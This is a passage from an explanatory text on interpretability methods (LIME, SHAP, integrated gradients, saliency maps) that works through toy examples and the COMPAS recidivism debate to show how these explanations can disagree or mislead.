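Its coefficients correctly describe single changes. Switching feature 1 off would raise the output from 1 to 1.5, and switching feature 2 off would change nothing. But reading −0.5 as "feature 1 lowered your score" is correct only in comparison with (0,1). The score in row 4 is higher than the score for (0,0).

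LIME's neighbourhood has no sharp boundary because the weights decrease gradually with distance. Suppose the sample contains all four rows equally often and D is the straight-line distance. Each row that differs from the explained row in one feature then has weight r = exp(−1/σ²), and (0,0) has weight r². Weighted least squares gives feature 1 a coefficient of (−0.5 + 1.5r)/(1 + r) and feature 2 a coefficient of 2r/(1 + r).

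| Kernel width σ | Weight of each neighbour | Weight of (0,0) | Coefficient of feature 1 | Coefficient of feature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.0003 | −0.46 | 0.04 |
| 0.95 | 0.33 | 0.11 | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.78 | 0.61 | 0.38 | 0.88 |
| Very large | 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

At a width of about 0.95, the explanation includes only feature 2, when a correct explanation of row 4 would include only feature 1. Nothing in the model justifies choosing one width over another.

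### Kernel width and sampling in practice

Garreau and von Luxburg (2020) found a similar effect in a setting closer to ordinary use than the two-feature example. Their paper, *Explaining the Explainer*, gives what they describe as the first theoretical analysis of LIME.

They studied the version of LIME for tables of numbers. It cuts the range of each feature into boxes, by default at the quartiles of the training data. The surrogate's inputs record only whether each feature of a sample is in the same box as that feature of x. For their main result, they assumed that the black box is linear too, which ought to be the easiest case.

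With enough samples, each coefficient settles at the black box's true slope for that feature, multiplied by the difference between the feature's average inside the box and its average outside. Both averages give closer samples more weight. If the black box doesn't use a feature, the slope and the coefficient are both zero, as a user would want.

The sizes of LIME's coefficients can be misleading. In one experiment, the data had ten features and the black box was 10x₁ − 10x₂. With a kernel width of 1, LIME's coefficients were about 11.4 for the first feature, −4.1 for the second and close to 0 for the rest. The first coefficient was nearly three times the size of the second, although the black box's two slopes are equally steep. Garreau and von Luxburg advise against reading much into the coefficients' values.

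A feature that matters can get a coefficient of zero when the weighted samples centre on the middle of the box, because the averages inside and outside the box are then equal. In the same experiment, changing the width from 1 to 0.53 removed the second feature from the explanation. The first feature kept its coefficient, so a user would have had no sign that anything was missing. The theory doesn't provide a rule for choosing the width, and the two researchers described finding one as an open problem.

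Random sampling is a separate and more manageable problem. Their bound on the sampling error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of samples, so quadrupling the samples halves it. If a user runs LIME twice and gets the same list, the sample is probably large enough, but this isn't evidence that the kernel width is right, since both runs used the same one. Adding samples also doesn't make the surrogate accurate, because even at x itself, the gap between its prediction and the black box's generally doesn't shrink to zero.

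This first analysis simplified LIME's distance measure and left out its penalty on large coefficients. Garreau and von Luxburg (2020) then analysed the default implementation in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*. They confirmed that LIME behaves well on linear models, but found artefacts that may make its explanations misleading for models that divide the inputs into regions, such as regression trees. For image models, according to *What does LIME really see in images?* (2021), the coefficient of a patch is close to a sum of integrated gradients over its pixels if the model is smooth. An integrated gradient adds up the model's sensitivity to a pixel along a path from a reference image to the real one.

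*Counterfactuals and Causability in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021) reports that Tan and colleagues used LIME to demonstrate three sources of uncertainty: the random sampling, the choice of how close the samples should be to the input, and differences between the inputs being explained. More computing time removes only the uncertainty from random sampling.

### COMPAS and race

An analyst using LIME can query the black box at will. The news organisation ProPublica could not query COMPAS, a secret score that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will offend again. For its investigation, it had only the scores of real defendants and some facts about them.

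*How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes how ProPublica used a public records request to obtain the 2013 and 2014 COMPAS scores of 18,610 people in Broward County, Florida, and matched them to criminal records. ProPublica then fitted a logistic regression, a linear model for the log-odds of a yes-or-no outcome, to data on 6,172 defendants. The outcome was whether COMPAS had rated the defendant medium or high risk instead of low. The inputs were race, gender, three age bands, number of prior offences, seriousness of the charge, and whether the defendant reoffended within two years.

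The coefficient for black defendants was 0.477, with a standard error of 0.069. ProPublica reported this as a 45% higher chance of a higher score. That figure matches a comparison between a white man and a black man, both aged 25 to 45, who had no prior offences, faced a felony charge and did not reoffend. In the regression, the white man has about an 18% chance of a medium or high score and the black man about 26%.

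"Machine Bias", ProPublica's main article, called this a test that "isolated the effect of race" from the other factors. It also reported that race is not one of the 137 questions behind the scores, so the reporters weren't claiming that the formula has an entry for race. Their regression could hardly reconstruct the formula anyway, because it includes later offending, which nobody knew when COMPAS produced the scores.

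Rudin nevertheless treats the regression as an explanation model for COMPAS, and objects to ProPublica inferring from it that the score depends on race. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020) develop the objection in *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction*. They repeated the regression on slightly different data and also found a large coefficient for race, but they dispute what it means, for two reasons.

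One reason is that age does not appear to have the constant yearly effect given in COMPAS's documentation. If it did, the lowest scores at each age, which should belong to people with no criminal history, would lie on a straight line. In the data they lie on a curve that is steepest for the young. Rudin and colleagues estimate that the raw score for violent reoffending falls by about 0.2 points a year until just before age 22 and by 0.07 a year after that. An 18-year-old would therefore score about 0.6 points higher than a 21-year-old with the same record, but ProPublica's regression puts both in the "less than 25" band. Black defendants in the county were younger on average. If this is also true within the bands, the race coefficient will include some of the effect of age.

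In a 2018 preprint, Rudin, Wang and Coker criticized ProPublica for assuming that the effect of age was linear. They corrected this in the published version, which states that ProPublica used three age bands. These bands still fit a steep curve poorly.

Their other reason is that an accurate model that includes race doesn't prove that COMPAS uses race, as Rudin's race example shows. To test whether race improved predictions, they subtracted their estimate of the age effect from the general score and tried to predict the remainder with and without race. Adding race reduced the typical error of a linear model from 0.573 to 0.562 and that of a random forest from 0.533 to 0.524. Two other methods improved by similarly small amounts. They hypothesise that COMPAS depends on race at most weakly once age and criminal history are taken into account.

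The racial gap could be larger than these small improvements suggest. If half the defendants were black and race were unrelated to the other predictors, a gap of about 0.22 points between the groups would be enough to produce the linear model's improvement. By Rudin and colleagues' estimate, that is equivalent to an age difference of about four years for a defendant under 33.

Even a gap of that size wouldn't reveal its cause. Rudin and colleagues had none of the 22 questionnaire items on work, education and drug use. One question on the questionnaire is how hard it is to find a job above the minimum wage, and the answers could easily differ by race. Rudin and colleagues acknowledge that their hypotheses can be checked only by the designers of COMPAS. The available scores fit both a formula that relies heavily on such answers and one that hardly uses them.

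ProPublica's regression therefore shows only that, among defendants who were similar on a few coarse measures, black defendants tended to get higher scores. It doesn't establish that the regression "isolated the effect of race", because finer differences in age, or answers that ProPublica never saw, may account for some or all of the gap.

Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, disputed ProPublica's analysis from the start, and three criminologists published a rejoinder, *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses* (Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp). In a 2020 reply to Rudin and colleagues, Jackson and Mendoza objected that the published formula was only an informal description and should not have been read literally. Rudin and colleagues answered in *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring* that it was an equation, and asked whether the real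 formula first transforms age in some proprietary way. If it does, their curve may be right about COMPAS and the documentation incomplete.

### Unequal error rates

ProPublica made a second claim that doesn't depend on any surrogate. It compared the scores of 7,214 defendants with what happened over the next two years:

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Rated medium or high, among those who did not reoffend | 45% | 23% |
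| Rated low, among those who reoffended | 28% | 48% |
| Reoffended, among those rated medium or high | 63% | 59% |

Anyone with the scores and the later records can check these percentages without knowing how COMPAS works, but the percentages don't show how it works. Rudin and colleagues built a model that uses only age and found it as unfair as COMPAS by ProPublica's standard. When one group has more young people, a model based on age will give high-risk scores to more of its members, including many who never reoffend.

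Rudin and colleagues also argue in their preprint that the error rates are the wrong evidence of bias. They say ProPublica implied that a score based only on age and criminal history would be fair, because its regression controlled for those two factors, yet the error rates are not adjusted for them. This is a disagreement about which standard of fairness to apply, and ProPublica could reasonably have wanted both the adjusted comparison and the unadjusted error rates. If Northpointe published its formula, people could see whether COMPAS relies on answers that stand in for race, but the error rates of 45% and 23% would stay the same.

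## Shapley values as explanations

LIME's explanation of row 4 depended on the kernel width the analyst chose. Shapley values are attractive partly because they seem to require no such choice. They come from game theory, where a short list of conditions allows only one way to divide a total among the people who produced it.

### Dividing a total among players

A cooperative game has a set N of n players and a value function v, which gives the worth of every coalition (subset of players). In 1953, Lloyd Shapley published a rule for dividing the total worth, v(N), among the players. Suppose the players arrive one at a time. When player i joins a coalition S, the coalition's worth changes by v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S), which is i's marginal contribution. This usually depends on who is already there. For example, a second goalkeeper adds less to a team than the first. The rule gives each player the average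 of their marginal contributions over all n! orders of arrival, to avoid favouring any one order.

The members of S, and nobody else, arrive before i in |S|!(n − |S| − 1)! of these orders, because the players before i can arrive in any order and so can the players after. The average is therefore

φᵢ = Σ [|S|!(n − |S| − 1)!/n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)], summing over every coalition S without i

The Shapley value is the only division that meets four conditions, which *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) sets out for the case of models:

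- **Efficiency.** The shares add up to v(N) − v(∅), where ∅ is the empty coalition.
- **Symmetry.** Two players who would add the same amount to every coalition get the same share.
- **Null player.** A player who never adds anything gets nothing.
- **Linearity.** If a game is the sum of two others, each player's share is the sum of the shares in those two.

The proof uses the fact that any game is a sum of simple games, in each of which one group earns a fixed amount (possibly negative) if all its members are present and nothing otherwise. In a simple game, players outside the group are null players and get nothing, and the members split the amount equally, by symmetry and efficiency. By linearity, each player's share in the original game is the sum of their shares in the simple games, so the axioms allow only one allocation.

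### Features as players

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, applied this rule to machine learning and called the result SHAP, for SHapley Additive exPlanations. The players are the features of the input x. A coalition's worth is the model's expected output when the features in the coalition have the values they have in x:

v(S) = E[f(z) | z_S = x_S]

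Lundberg and Lee use the expected prediction as a coalition's value because most models can't run with some of their inputs missing. The value of the empty coalition is the average prediction and the value of the full coalition is f(x), so the scores add up to the difference between the two.

Lundberg and Lee restate the uniqueness result for Shapley values in terms of three properties. Local accuracy requires the average prediction plus all the scores to equal f(x). Missingness gives an absent feature a score of zero. Consistency means that if a model changes so that a feature adds at least as much to every coalition as before, the feature's score must not fall. Only Shapley values have all three properties, and they conclude that LIME, with its usual settings, violates local accuracy, consistency or both. But the theorem assumes a value function has already been chosen, and *Local Additive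 Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that this choice remains open and affects the result.

With 30 features there are about a billion coalitions, so analysts usually estimate the scores. Lundberg and Lee's Kernel SHAP does this by fitting a linear surrogate to the coalition values, much as LIME does, but with weights that the three properties dictate. A coalition of k features out of M has the weight

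(M − 1) / [(M choose k) × k × (M − k)]

With ten features, a coalition of one or nine gets 70 times the weight of a coalition of five. The empty and full coalitions have infinite weight, so the surrogate must match the average prediction for the empty coalition and f(x) for the full one. Kernel SHAP therefore has no kernel width to choose, but the analyst still has to decide how to handle features outside the coalition when computing v.

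### Correlated features

*Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados et al., 2025) describes two common choices of value function. The conditional (or observational) value function draws the missing features from cases that share the known ones, as in the formula above. The interventional value function draws them from the whole population, regardless of the known features.

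Suppose a lender's model returns 1 for applicants with a high income and 0 for everyone else. The lender also records whether an applicant lives in a wealthy postcode, but the model ignores this. Half the applicants have both a high income and a wealthy postcode, and the other half have neither. For an applicant who has both, the two choices give these results:

| | Conditional | Interventional |
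|---|---|---|
| Value of the empty coalition | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Value of income alone | 1 | 1 |
| Value of postcode alone | 1 | 1/2 |
| Value of both | 1 | 1 |
| Score for income | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Score for postcode | 1/4 | 0 |

Conditional Shapley values split the credit between income and postcode because income can be inferred from postcode. Interventional Shapley values give the postcode no credit, but computing them requires running the model on inputs that combine high incomes with poor postcodes, a combination that never occurs in the data.

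Lundberg and Lee define SHAP by the conditional expectation but often approximate it by assuming that the features are independent, which gives the interventional version. In *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (2019), Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum argue that this approximation is the right definition and that the official justification for it is wrong. In their view, researchers who have tried to improve SHAP by estimating the conditional expectation more accurately have made it worse.

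Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues review the dispute in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020). Some researchers want a method to pick up indirect influence like that of the postcode, while others find it paradoxical to credit a feature that the model ignores. Kumar and colleagues find serious problems with both versions of the method. The conditional version requires a further model of how the features are related, and the interventional version depends on the black box's outputs for inputs unlike its training data.

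In the lending example, the interventional version is arguably the more faithful account of the model. An auditor might still want to know that the model's decisions correlate with postcode, though that correlation depends as much on the applicants as on the model.

*Causal Shapley Values* offers a third option, based on what would happen if someone set a feature's value. If income determined where people lived and the model used only the postcode, income would get credit for its effect through the postcode. The analyst needs to know what causes what, which they can't learn from the model. Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, argue more generally that even a faithful account of an accurate model doesn't establish how the phenomenon works.

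### Shapley scores for the four-row example

If the four inputs are equally likely, the two features are independent and both value functions give the same answer, so the dispute over correlated features doesn't arise. Létoffé and colleagues calculate the coalition values for f(1,1) = 1:

| Features fixed at 1 | Rows to average | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1, 2, 3 and 4 | 3/4 |
| Feature 1 | 3 and 4 | 1 |
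| Feature 2 | 2 and 4 | 5/4 |
| Both | 4 | 1 |

With two players there are only two orders of arrival:

| Order | Feature 1 adds | Feature 2 adds |
|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 first | 1 − 3/4 = 1/4 | 1 − 1 = 0 |
| Feature 2 first | 1 − 5/4 = −1/4 | 5/4 − 3/4 = 1/2 |
| Average | 0 | 1/4 |

The scores add up to 1/4, which is the difference between the prediction (1) and the average output (3/4), as efficiency requires. But feature 1 scores 0 even though its value alone guarantees the output, and feature 2 scores 1/4 even though it cannot change the output while feature 1 stays at 1.

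The arithmetic is correct. The value function gives the expected output when some features are known and the rest are random. Someone who learns that feature 2 is 1 before learning feature 1 should raise their expectation from 3/4 to 5/4. That increase is irrelevant to an input whose first feature is known to be 1, but the Shapley value gives it half the weight. The result is also consistent with the null player condition, because feature 2 affects f when feature 1 is 0.

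The exact zero for feature 1 depends on the assumption that the rows are equally likely. If feature 1 is on with probability p and feature 2 is independently on with probability q, the same calculation gives feature 1 a score of (1 − p)(1/2 − q) and feature 2 a score of (1 − p)(1 − q). Feature 1 scores zero only if q is 1/2 or p is 1. Feature 2 gets an undeserved positive score whenever p and q are both below 1. If q is above 3/4 and p is below 1, feature 1's score is negative but larger in absolute size than feature 2's.

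### The logic-based critique

Huang and Marques-Silva began a series of criticisms of Shapley values with *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023). They call a feature relevant to a prediction if it belongs to at least one sufficient set. Each sufficient set can be written as a rule that guarantees the prediction, and an irrelevant feature appears in none of these rules. In row 4 the only sufficient set is feature 1, so feature 2 is irrelevant. Huang and Marques-Silva, later joined by Létoffé, call SHAP scores misleading if they give a relevant feature a zero score or an irrelevant feature a nonzero score.

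They have found many such cases. The four-row example belongs to a family of models that differ only in a number α. Feature 1 always scores 0 in this family and feature 2 scores α, so an irrelevant feature's score can be as large as one likes. The problem isn't limited to tables of zeros and ones. Létoffé and colleagues also describe a model with two continuous features and a continuous output, in which the relevant feature scores 0 and the irrelevant one scores 1/2.

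In *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023), Marques-Silva and Huang suggest a reason. Every coalition is acceptable in game theory, but they think some sets of features shouldn't count in an explanation of a prediction. In row 4, feature 2 gets all its credit from joining the empty coalition, where feature 1 is not fixed.

Their remedy keeps Shapley's formula and changes the value function. A coalition is worth 1 if fixing its features guarantees the prediction, and 0 otherwise. In row 4, this makes {1} and {1,2} worth 1 and the other two coalitions worth 0. Feature 1 adds 1 in both orders and feature 2 adds nothing, so the corrected scores are 1 and 0. With this value function, a feature scores zero exactly when it is irrelevant. Renumbering a classifier's classes also leaves the scores unchanged, whereas SHAP's averages treat class labels as quantities.

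These scores leave out information that SHAP includes. They don't show how much a feature changed the output, and because they are never negative, they don't show whether it raised or lowered it. They can also be equal for very different models. Suppose one lender approves applicants who have a job *or* savings, and another requires a job *and* savings. For an applicant who has both, the corrected scores are 1/2 and 1/2 at either lender, though only the first would still approve her if she lost her job. If all four combinations of job and savings are equally likely, SHAP's scores are 1/8 each at the first lender and 3/8 each at the second.

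The corrected scores are hard to compute in general. They are zero for exactly the irrelevant features, so computing them exactly also identifies the relevant features, which can itself be hard. *Shapley Revisited* (2025) applies similar reasoning to queries about paths in a database. Deciding whether a link lies on at least one non-repeating path between two points is NP-complete, so a measure that separates relevant links from irrelevant ones can't be computed quickly on every database unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. The critics' program, nuSHAP, estimates the scores by sampling orders of arrival. If a feature makes a difference in very few orders, the sample may miss them all, and the feature will wrongly appear irrelevant.

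### How far the two rankings differ

Létoffé and colleagues compared SHAP with nuSHAP on eleven data sets, using five kinds of classifier. They explained 50 predictions for each tabular data set and 20 for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. For each prediction, they ranked the features by each score and compared the two top fives using rank-biased overlap, which is 0 for lists with nothing in common and 1 for identical lists.

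The mean overlap was 0.84 on the iris flower data, 0.70 and 0.53 on two small benchmark sets, 0.05 on one of the larger sets and 0.0 on MNIST. Using the absolute size of SHAP's scores gave the same figures for iris and MNIST. Létoffé and colleagues conclude that there is "essentially no correlation" between the two programs, which is a fair description of MNIST but not of iris. The iris overlap is well above the 0.4 to 0.5 expected from two random rankings, a
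baseline that is high because the data have only four features.

Low overlap also doesn't show which ranking is wrong. It counts against SHAP only if one already accepts the corrected scores as the standard. In this experiment, nuSHAP treated a set of features as sufficient if none of the inputs that SHAP had sampled was a counterexample, which doesn't prove that the set is sufficient for all possible inputs. With hundreds of pixels and a limited sample, many sets may pass this test even though they guarantee nothing about the model.

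### Average contributions and guarantees

A defender of SHAP can reply that an average contribution and a guarantee answer different questions. Lundberg and Lee present their scores as explaining how to get from the average prediction to the one at hand. If that is the question, 0 and 1/4 are a correct answer for row 4. Létoffé and colleagues distinguish between selecting features, which answers a "why" question, and attribution, which rates the features' relative importance. A defender could accept that distinction and still deny that a feature's relative importance must depend on its membership in sufficient sets.

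In *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023), Huang and Marques-Silva respond to objections by arguing that their many counterexamples already prove that Shapley values mislead people about feature importance for arbitrarily many classifiers. They say future work should identify any families of classifiers that are safe and prove that they are. But more counterexamples can't settle this disagreement, because a case counts as a counterexample only if one measures importance by sufficient sets.

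Their case is stronger against the way people read the scores. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) cites a study of eligibility criteria for cancer trials in which the researchers took a Shapley value close to zero to mean that a criterion had no effect on the hazard ratio, a measure of patient survival. Feature 1 in row 4 is a counterexample to this inference, since its score is zero but switching it off would change the output from 1 to 3/2. The reply about different questions defends the calculation, but it doesn't justify using the answer to one question as the answer to the other.

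In *The Explanation Game* (2025), Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé recommend giving up existing versions of SHAP where rigour matters most. This is sound advice for someone who needs to know what guarantees a decision, but it goes too far for an analyst who only wants to divide the gap between one prediction and the average among the features, because the corrected scores don't do that.

### One set of scores, many models

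SHAP scores may also fail to distinguish between models that behave very differently. Consider a second model, k(x₁, x₂) = 1/2 + x₂/2, which ignores feature 1:

| Input | f | k |
|---|---|---|
| (0,0) | −1/2 | 1/2 |
| (0,1) | 3/2 | 1 |
| (1,0) | 1 | 1/2 |
| (1,1) | 1 | 1 |

The models f and k both return 1 for the input (1,1) and have an average output of 3/4, and SHAP gives feature 1 a score of 0 and feature 2 a score of 1/4 in both. But feature 1 guarantees the output in f, while feature 2 guarantees it in k. Changing feature 2 to 0 leaves the output of f unchanged and halves the output of k.

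These two models belong to a larger family. For any number c, a model has the same scores for (1,1) if its outputs, in the order of the table, are 3/2 − 2c, c + 1/2, c and 1. Here c is the output when feature 2 is switched off, so the scores don't restrict what that output can be.

Bilodeau and colleagues prove a result of this kind for continuous features and attribution methods that are complete and linear. A method is *complete* if its scores add up to the difference between f(x) and the average output over some baseline distribution, such as the training data. It is *linear* if, whenever a model is a sum of functions of single features, each feature gets the score it would get if its own function were the whole model. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties.

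The theorem rests on two assumptions. First, the feature can vary over an interval around its present value, and the baseline includes some values outside the neighbourhood the user cares about. Second, the model could be any function from a class rich enough to include those that behave in a given way near x and are piecewise linear elsewhere. Ordinary neural networks of moderate size satisfy the second assumption.

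A user then looks at the scores and chooses between two hypotheses about the model near x, for example that the output rises with income or that it falls. Specificity is the chance that the user keeps the first hypothesis when it is true, and sensitivity is the chance that the user rejects it when the second is true. Both refer to the worst case among the models that fit the hypothesis. According to the theorem, whatever rule the user follows,

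specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Tossing a coin gives 1/2 for each, so no rule based on the scores alone can guarantee better results than guessing.

In a model with one feature, completeness fixes that feature's Shapley value at f(x) minus the model's average output. We can set the average, and with it the Shapley value, to any number by changing f away from x while leaving it unchanged near x. Two models can therefore have the same Shapley value at x even if one is increasing there and the other is decreasing.

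This is a worst-case result, and it might not apply to models trained in practice. Bilodeau and colleagues tested small neural networks on five tabular datasets and convolutional networks on three image datasets. They changed one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range and recorded how the model's output changed. They checked whether the attribution scores could predict which direction of change would raise the output, and whether the output was unusually sensitive to the feature. SHAP and integrated gradients did little better than guessing in almost all the experiments. Plain gradients, smoothed gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but on images every method was close to chance.

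A user can still infer some things from SHAP. The scores add up to the difference between the prediction and the model's average prediction. If the user knows that the model is linear, the scores also show the direction of each feature's effect, because with independent features each score is the feature's weight multiplied by its distance from the mean. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the gradient is reliable for very small changes to the input, where SHAP may not be.

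For other questions, they recommend stating exactly what one wants to know and then running the model on altered inputs. Suppose that the output can change at most L times as fast as the feature, and the user wants to detect a change of at least ε in the output when the feature moves by up to δ. A test with n random queries never raises a false alarm, and it detects a real effect with probability

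1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

With L = 1, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, five queries give a probability of 92%. The number of queries needed grows quickly if several features may change together. For ten features, such as ten pixels that might contain a watermark, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that detecting over 90% of real effects takes about 20,000 queries. In row 4, a single query, f(1,0), is enough to find out whether feature 2 matters while feature 1 stays on. But a loan applicant usually can't query the lender's model, so the lender would have to do it for her.

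Günther and colleagues take a more general approach. They start with all the models that a user considers possible and that give the observed prediction, then remove those that would have produced a different explanation. They call the explanation informative if the remaining set has a lower Rademacher complexity, which measures how well the functions in a set can match random labels. By this standard, SHAP explanations of decision trees are uninformative if the trees can have any depth, but become informative if the user knows that the tree is shallow. Günther and colleagues conjecture that a model has useful local explanations for every input only if it is already simple. This resembles Rudin's argument, but concerns what a user can learn from an explanation rather than whether the explanation could replace the model.

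They suggest that developers disclose something about the model along with the explanation, such as a limit on its complexity, or guarantee that the explanation holds throughout a region around the input. For example, suppose the developer of a model in the family with the same scores as f discloses that the effects of the two features simply add up. Then c must be 1/2 and the model must be k, so the user can work out all four outputs from the scores and the prediction. The developer of f could not truthfully make this disclosure.

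## Saliency maps and tests of faithfulness

LIME and SHAP only need to query the model. An analyst who also has a network's weights can use calculus. The gradient of an output with respect to the input lists how fast the output changes when one feature changes slightly and the others stay the same:

∇S(x) = (∂S/∂x₁, ..., ∂S/∂x_d)

Here S(x) is the network's score for one class and d is the number of features. A network is a chain of simple operations, so a program can compute all d slopes in a single backward pass from the output. This takes far less time than LIME's thousands of queries.

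### From gradient to heat map

The gradient for a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 entries, because each pixel has three colour values. A saliency map reduces the three entries at each pixel to one number, for example by keeping the largest, and shows that number as brightness or colour. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) scale each map to lie between −1 and 1 and draw it in two ways. One version shows absolute values, so a pixel that raises the score looks the same as one that lowers it, and the other uses different colours for positive and negative values.

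The gradient describes only how the output responds to very small changes in the input. Suppose a credit score rises with income up to $50,000 and is flat after that. For an applicant who earns $80,000, the gradient with respect to income is zero, although her income is the reason her score is high. This problem is called saturation.

Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan proposed in 2017, avoid it by adding up slopes along a straight line from a baseline input x̄ to the actual input x:

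IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x̄ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ [∂S(x̄ + α(x − x̄))/∂xᵢ] dα

The baseline represents the absence of the features. Analysts usually set it to zero, which for a photograph means a black image. As α goes from 0 to 1, the input changes from the baseline to x. The attributions add up to S(x) − S(x̄), so with a baseline of zero the method attributes the whole rise in the applicant's score to her income. But a black pixel gets an attribution of zero when the baseline is black, because xᵢ − x̄ᵢ is zero, even if the network's output depends on that pixel being black.

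### One prediction, several correct accounts

The four-row example gives outputs only for features equal to 0 or 1, and a gradient needs the values in between. The formula from earlier supplies them:

g(x₁, x₂) = −1/2 + (3/2)x₁ + 2x₂ − 2x₁x₂

Its slopes are 3/2 − 2x₂ for feature 1 and 2 − 2x₁ for feature 2. At (1,1) these are −1/2 and 0. For integrated gradients from (0,0), the line runs through the points (α, α), so the attributions are:

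- Feature 1: ∫₀¹ (3/2 − 2α) dα = 1/2
- Feature 2: ∫₀¹ (2 − 2α) dα = 1

The attributions add up to 3/2, the difference between g(1,1) = 1 and g(0,0) = −1/2. If the baseline is (1/2, 1/2) instead, they are 0 and 1/4, the same as SHAP's scores.

| Method | Feature 1 | Feature 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Linear surrogate, all four rows | 0.5 | 1 |
| Linear surrogate, row 4 and its two neighbours | −0.5 | 0 |
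| Linear surrogate, kernel width 0.95 | 0 | 0.5 |
| SHAP, rows equally likely | 0 | 0.25 |
| Shapley values with the corrected value function | 1 | 0 |
| Gradient at (1,1) | −0.5 | 0 |
| Integrated gradients from (0,0) | 0.5 | 1 |
| Integrated gradients from (1/2, 1/2) | 0 | 0.25 |

Every calculation in the table is correct. Depending on the method, feature 1 has a positive, negative or zero score and is either the more or the less important feature. The derivation of f(1,1) = 1 uses feature 1 alone, but feature 1 ranks first in only three of the eight rows. In two of those three, its score is negative because switching it off would raise the output to 3/2.

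The gradient also depends on how the function is defined between 0 and 1. Adding c·x₂(1 − x₂) to g leaves all four rows unchanged but makes the slope for feature 2 at (1,1) equal to −c, for any number c. A regression tree that splits each feature at 1/2 also matches the four rows, and both of its slopes at (1,1) are zero. A trained network defines the function between 0 and 1, so its gradient is well defined, but users may not be interested in inputs such as 0.9 for a feature that records whether someone has a criminal conviction.

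### Disagreement between methods

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, measured how often explanation methods disagree on real data. Of the 25 data scientists they interviewed, 84% said they had often encountered such disagreements. They also compared six methods: LIME, Kernel SHAP, the gradient, the gradient multiplied by the input, integrated gradients, and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input. Their six measures of agreement included the overlap between two methods' lists of top features, the share of top features with the same rank or the same sign in both lists, and the correlation between the full rankings.

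For a neural network trained on seven features of each defendant in the COMPAS data, ten of the fifteen pairs of methods had negative rank correlations for multiple defendants. The methods agreed more on the top five features, but two random lists of five out of seven features share 3.6 on average. For a network that sorts news articles by topic, most pairs gave the same rank to fewer than 10% of the top eleven words. On photographs, LIME and Kernel SHAP, which scored patches, had a rank correlation of 0.90, while integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which scored single pixels, had one of 0.001.

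Krishna and colleagues suggest that complex models may be harder to explain correctly, so different methods produce different false explanations. Some of the disagreement probably arises simply because the methods measure different things. On the COMPAS data, the gradient agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, and integrated gradients agreed strongly with the gradient multiplied by the input, but the two pairs disagreed with each other. The first pair measures sensitivity to small changes in the input, and the second measures something closer to each feature's contribution to the output.

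Gradients and integrated gradients can rank features differently even in a linear model, where both can be computed exactly. Suppose a credit score equals income in thousands of dollars minus ten times the number of late payments. For someone with an income of $40,000 and two late payments, the gradient is 1 for income and −10 for late payments, so late payments rank first by magnitude. Integrated gradients from a baseline of zero are 40 and −20, so income ranks first.

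*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models partly for agreement between explanation methods, so that developers can control how much the methods disagree. This changes the model as well as the explanations. If g lost its interaction term, −2x₁x₂, the gradient and integrated gradients from (0,0) would agree exactly, but g would no longer match f. Agreement is also weak evidence of faithfulness, since methods can share a fault. In the table, SHAP and the surrogate with kernel width 0.95 both give feature 1 a score of zero.

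### The husky and the flute

A single method can also produce nearly the same saliency map for two different labels. Rudin gives the example of a photograph of a dog, where the maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" look essentially the same. Both maps show which parts of the picture affect the scores, but not what the network does with those parts, so neither explains why the network would choose one label over the other.

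In a model with two classes, the saliency maps for the two classes can be identical. If a lender's model gives "approve" a score of s and "refuse" a score of −s, the gradients of the two scores differ only in sign, and a map of absolute values removes the sign. An applicant would see the same map whether it was meant to explain an approval or a refusal.

Rudin objects that researchers tend to publish only the saliency map for the correct label. Readers see a highlighted dog beside the word "husky" and conclude that the network recognised the dog, although the map for a wrong label might have looked just as convincing. Publishing maps for several labels would take little extra work.

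### Randomizing the weights and labels

Adebayo and colleagues tested whether a saliency map would change if the network had learned nothing. They replaced the weights of a trained network with random numbers, starting at the output and working back toward the input, and compared the map at each stage with the original. This took 17 stages for Inception v3, a network that classifies photographs. They also randomized each layer on its own, and repeated the tests on smaller networks trained on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing.

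A second test used a network trained on shuffled labels until it had memorised over 95% of them. Such a network does no better than chance on new images, so a method that explains the relation between images and labels should produce a different map for it than for a network trained on the true labels.

The plain gradient changed substantially in both tests, as did GradCAM, which makes a coarse map from the slopes at the last convolutional layer. Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM failed. Guided Backpropagation computes the gradient but sets negative values to zero as it passes back through certain units in the network, and Guided GradCAM multiplies the resulting map by GradCAM's. Randomizing the weights hardly changed the maps from these two methods, which looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that marks sharp transitions in an image without using a model or training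 data.

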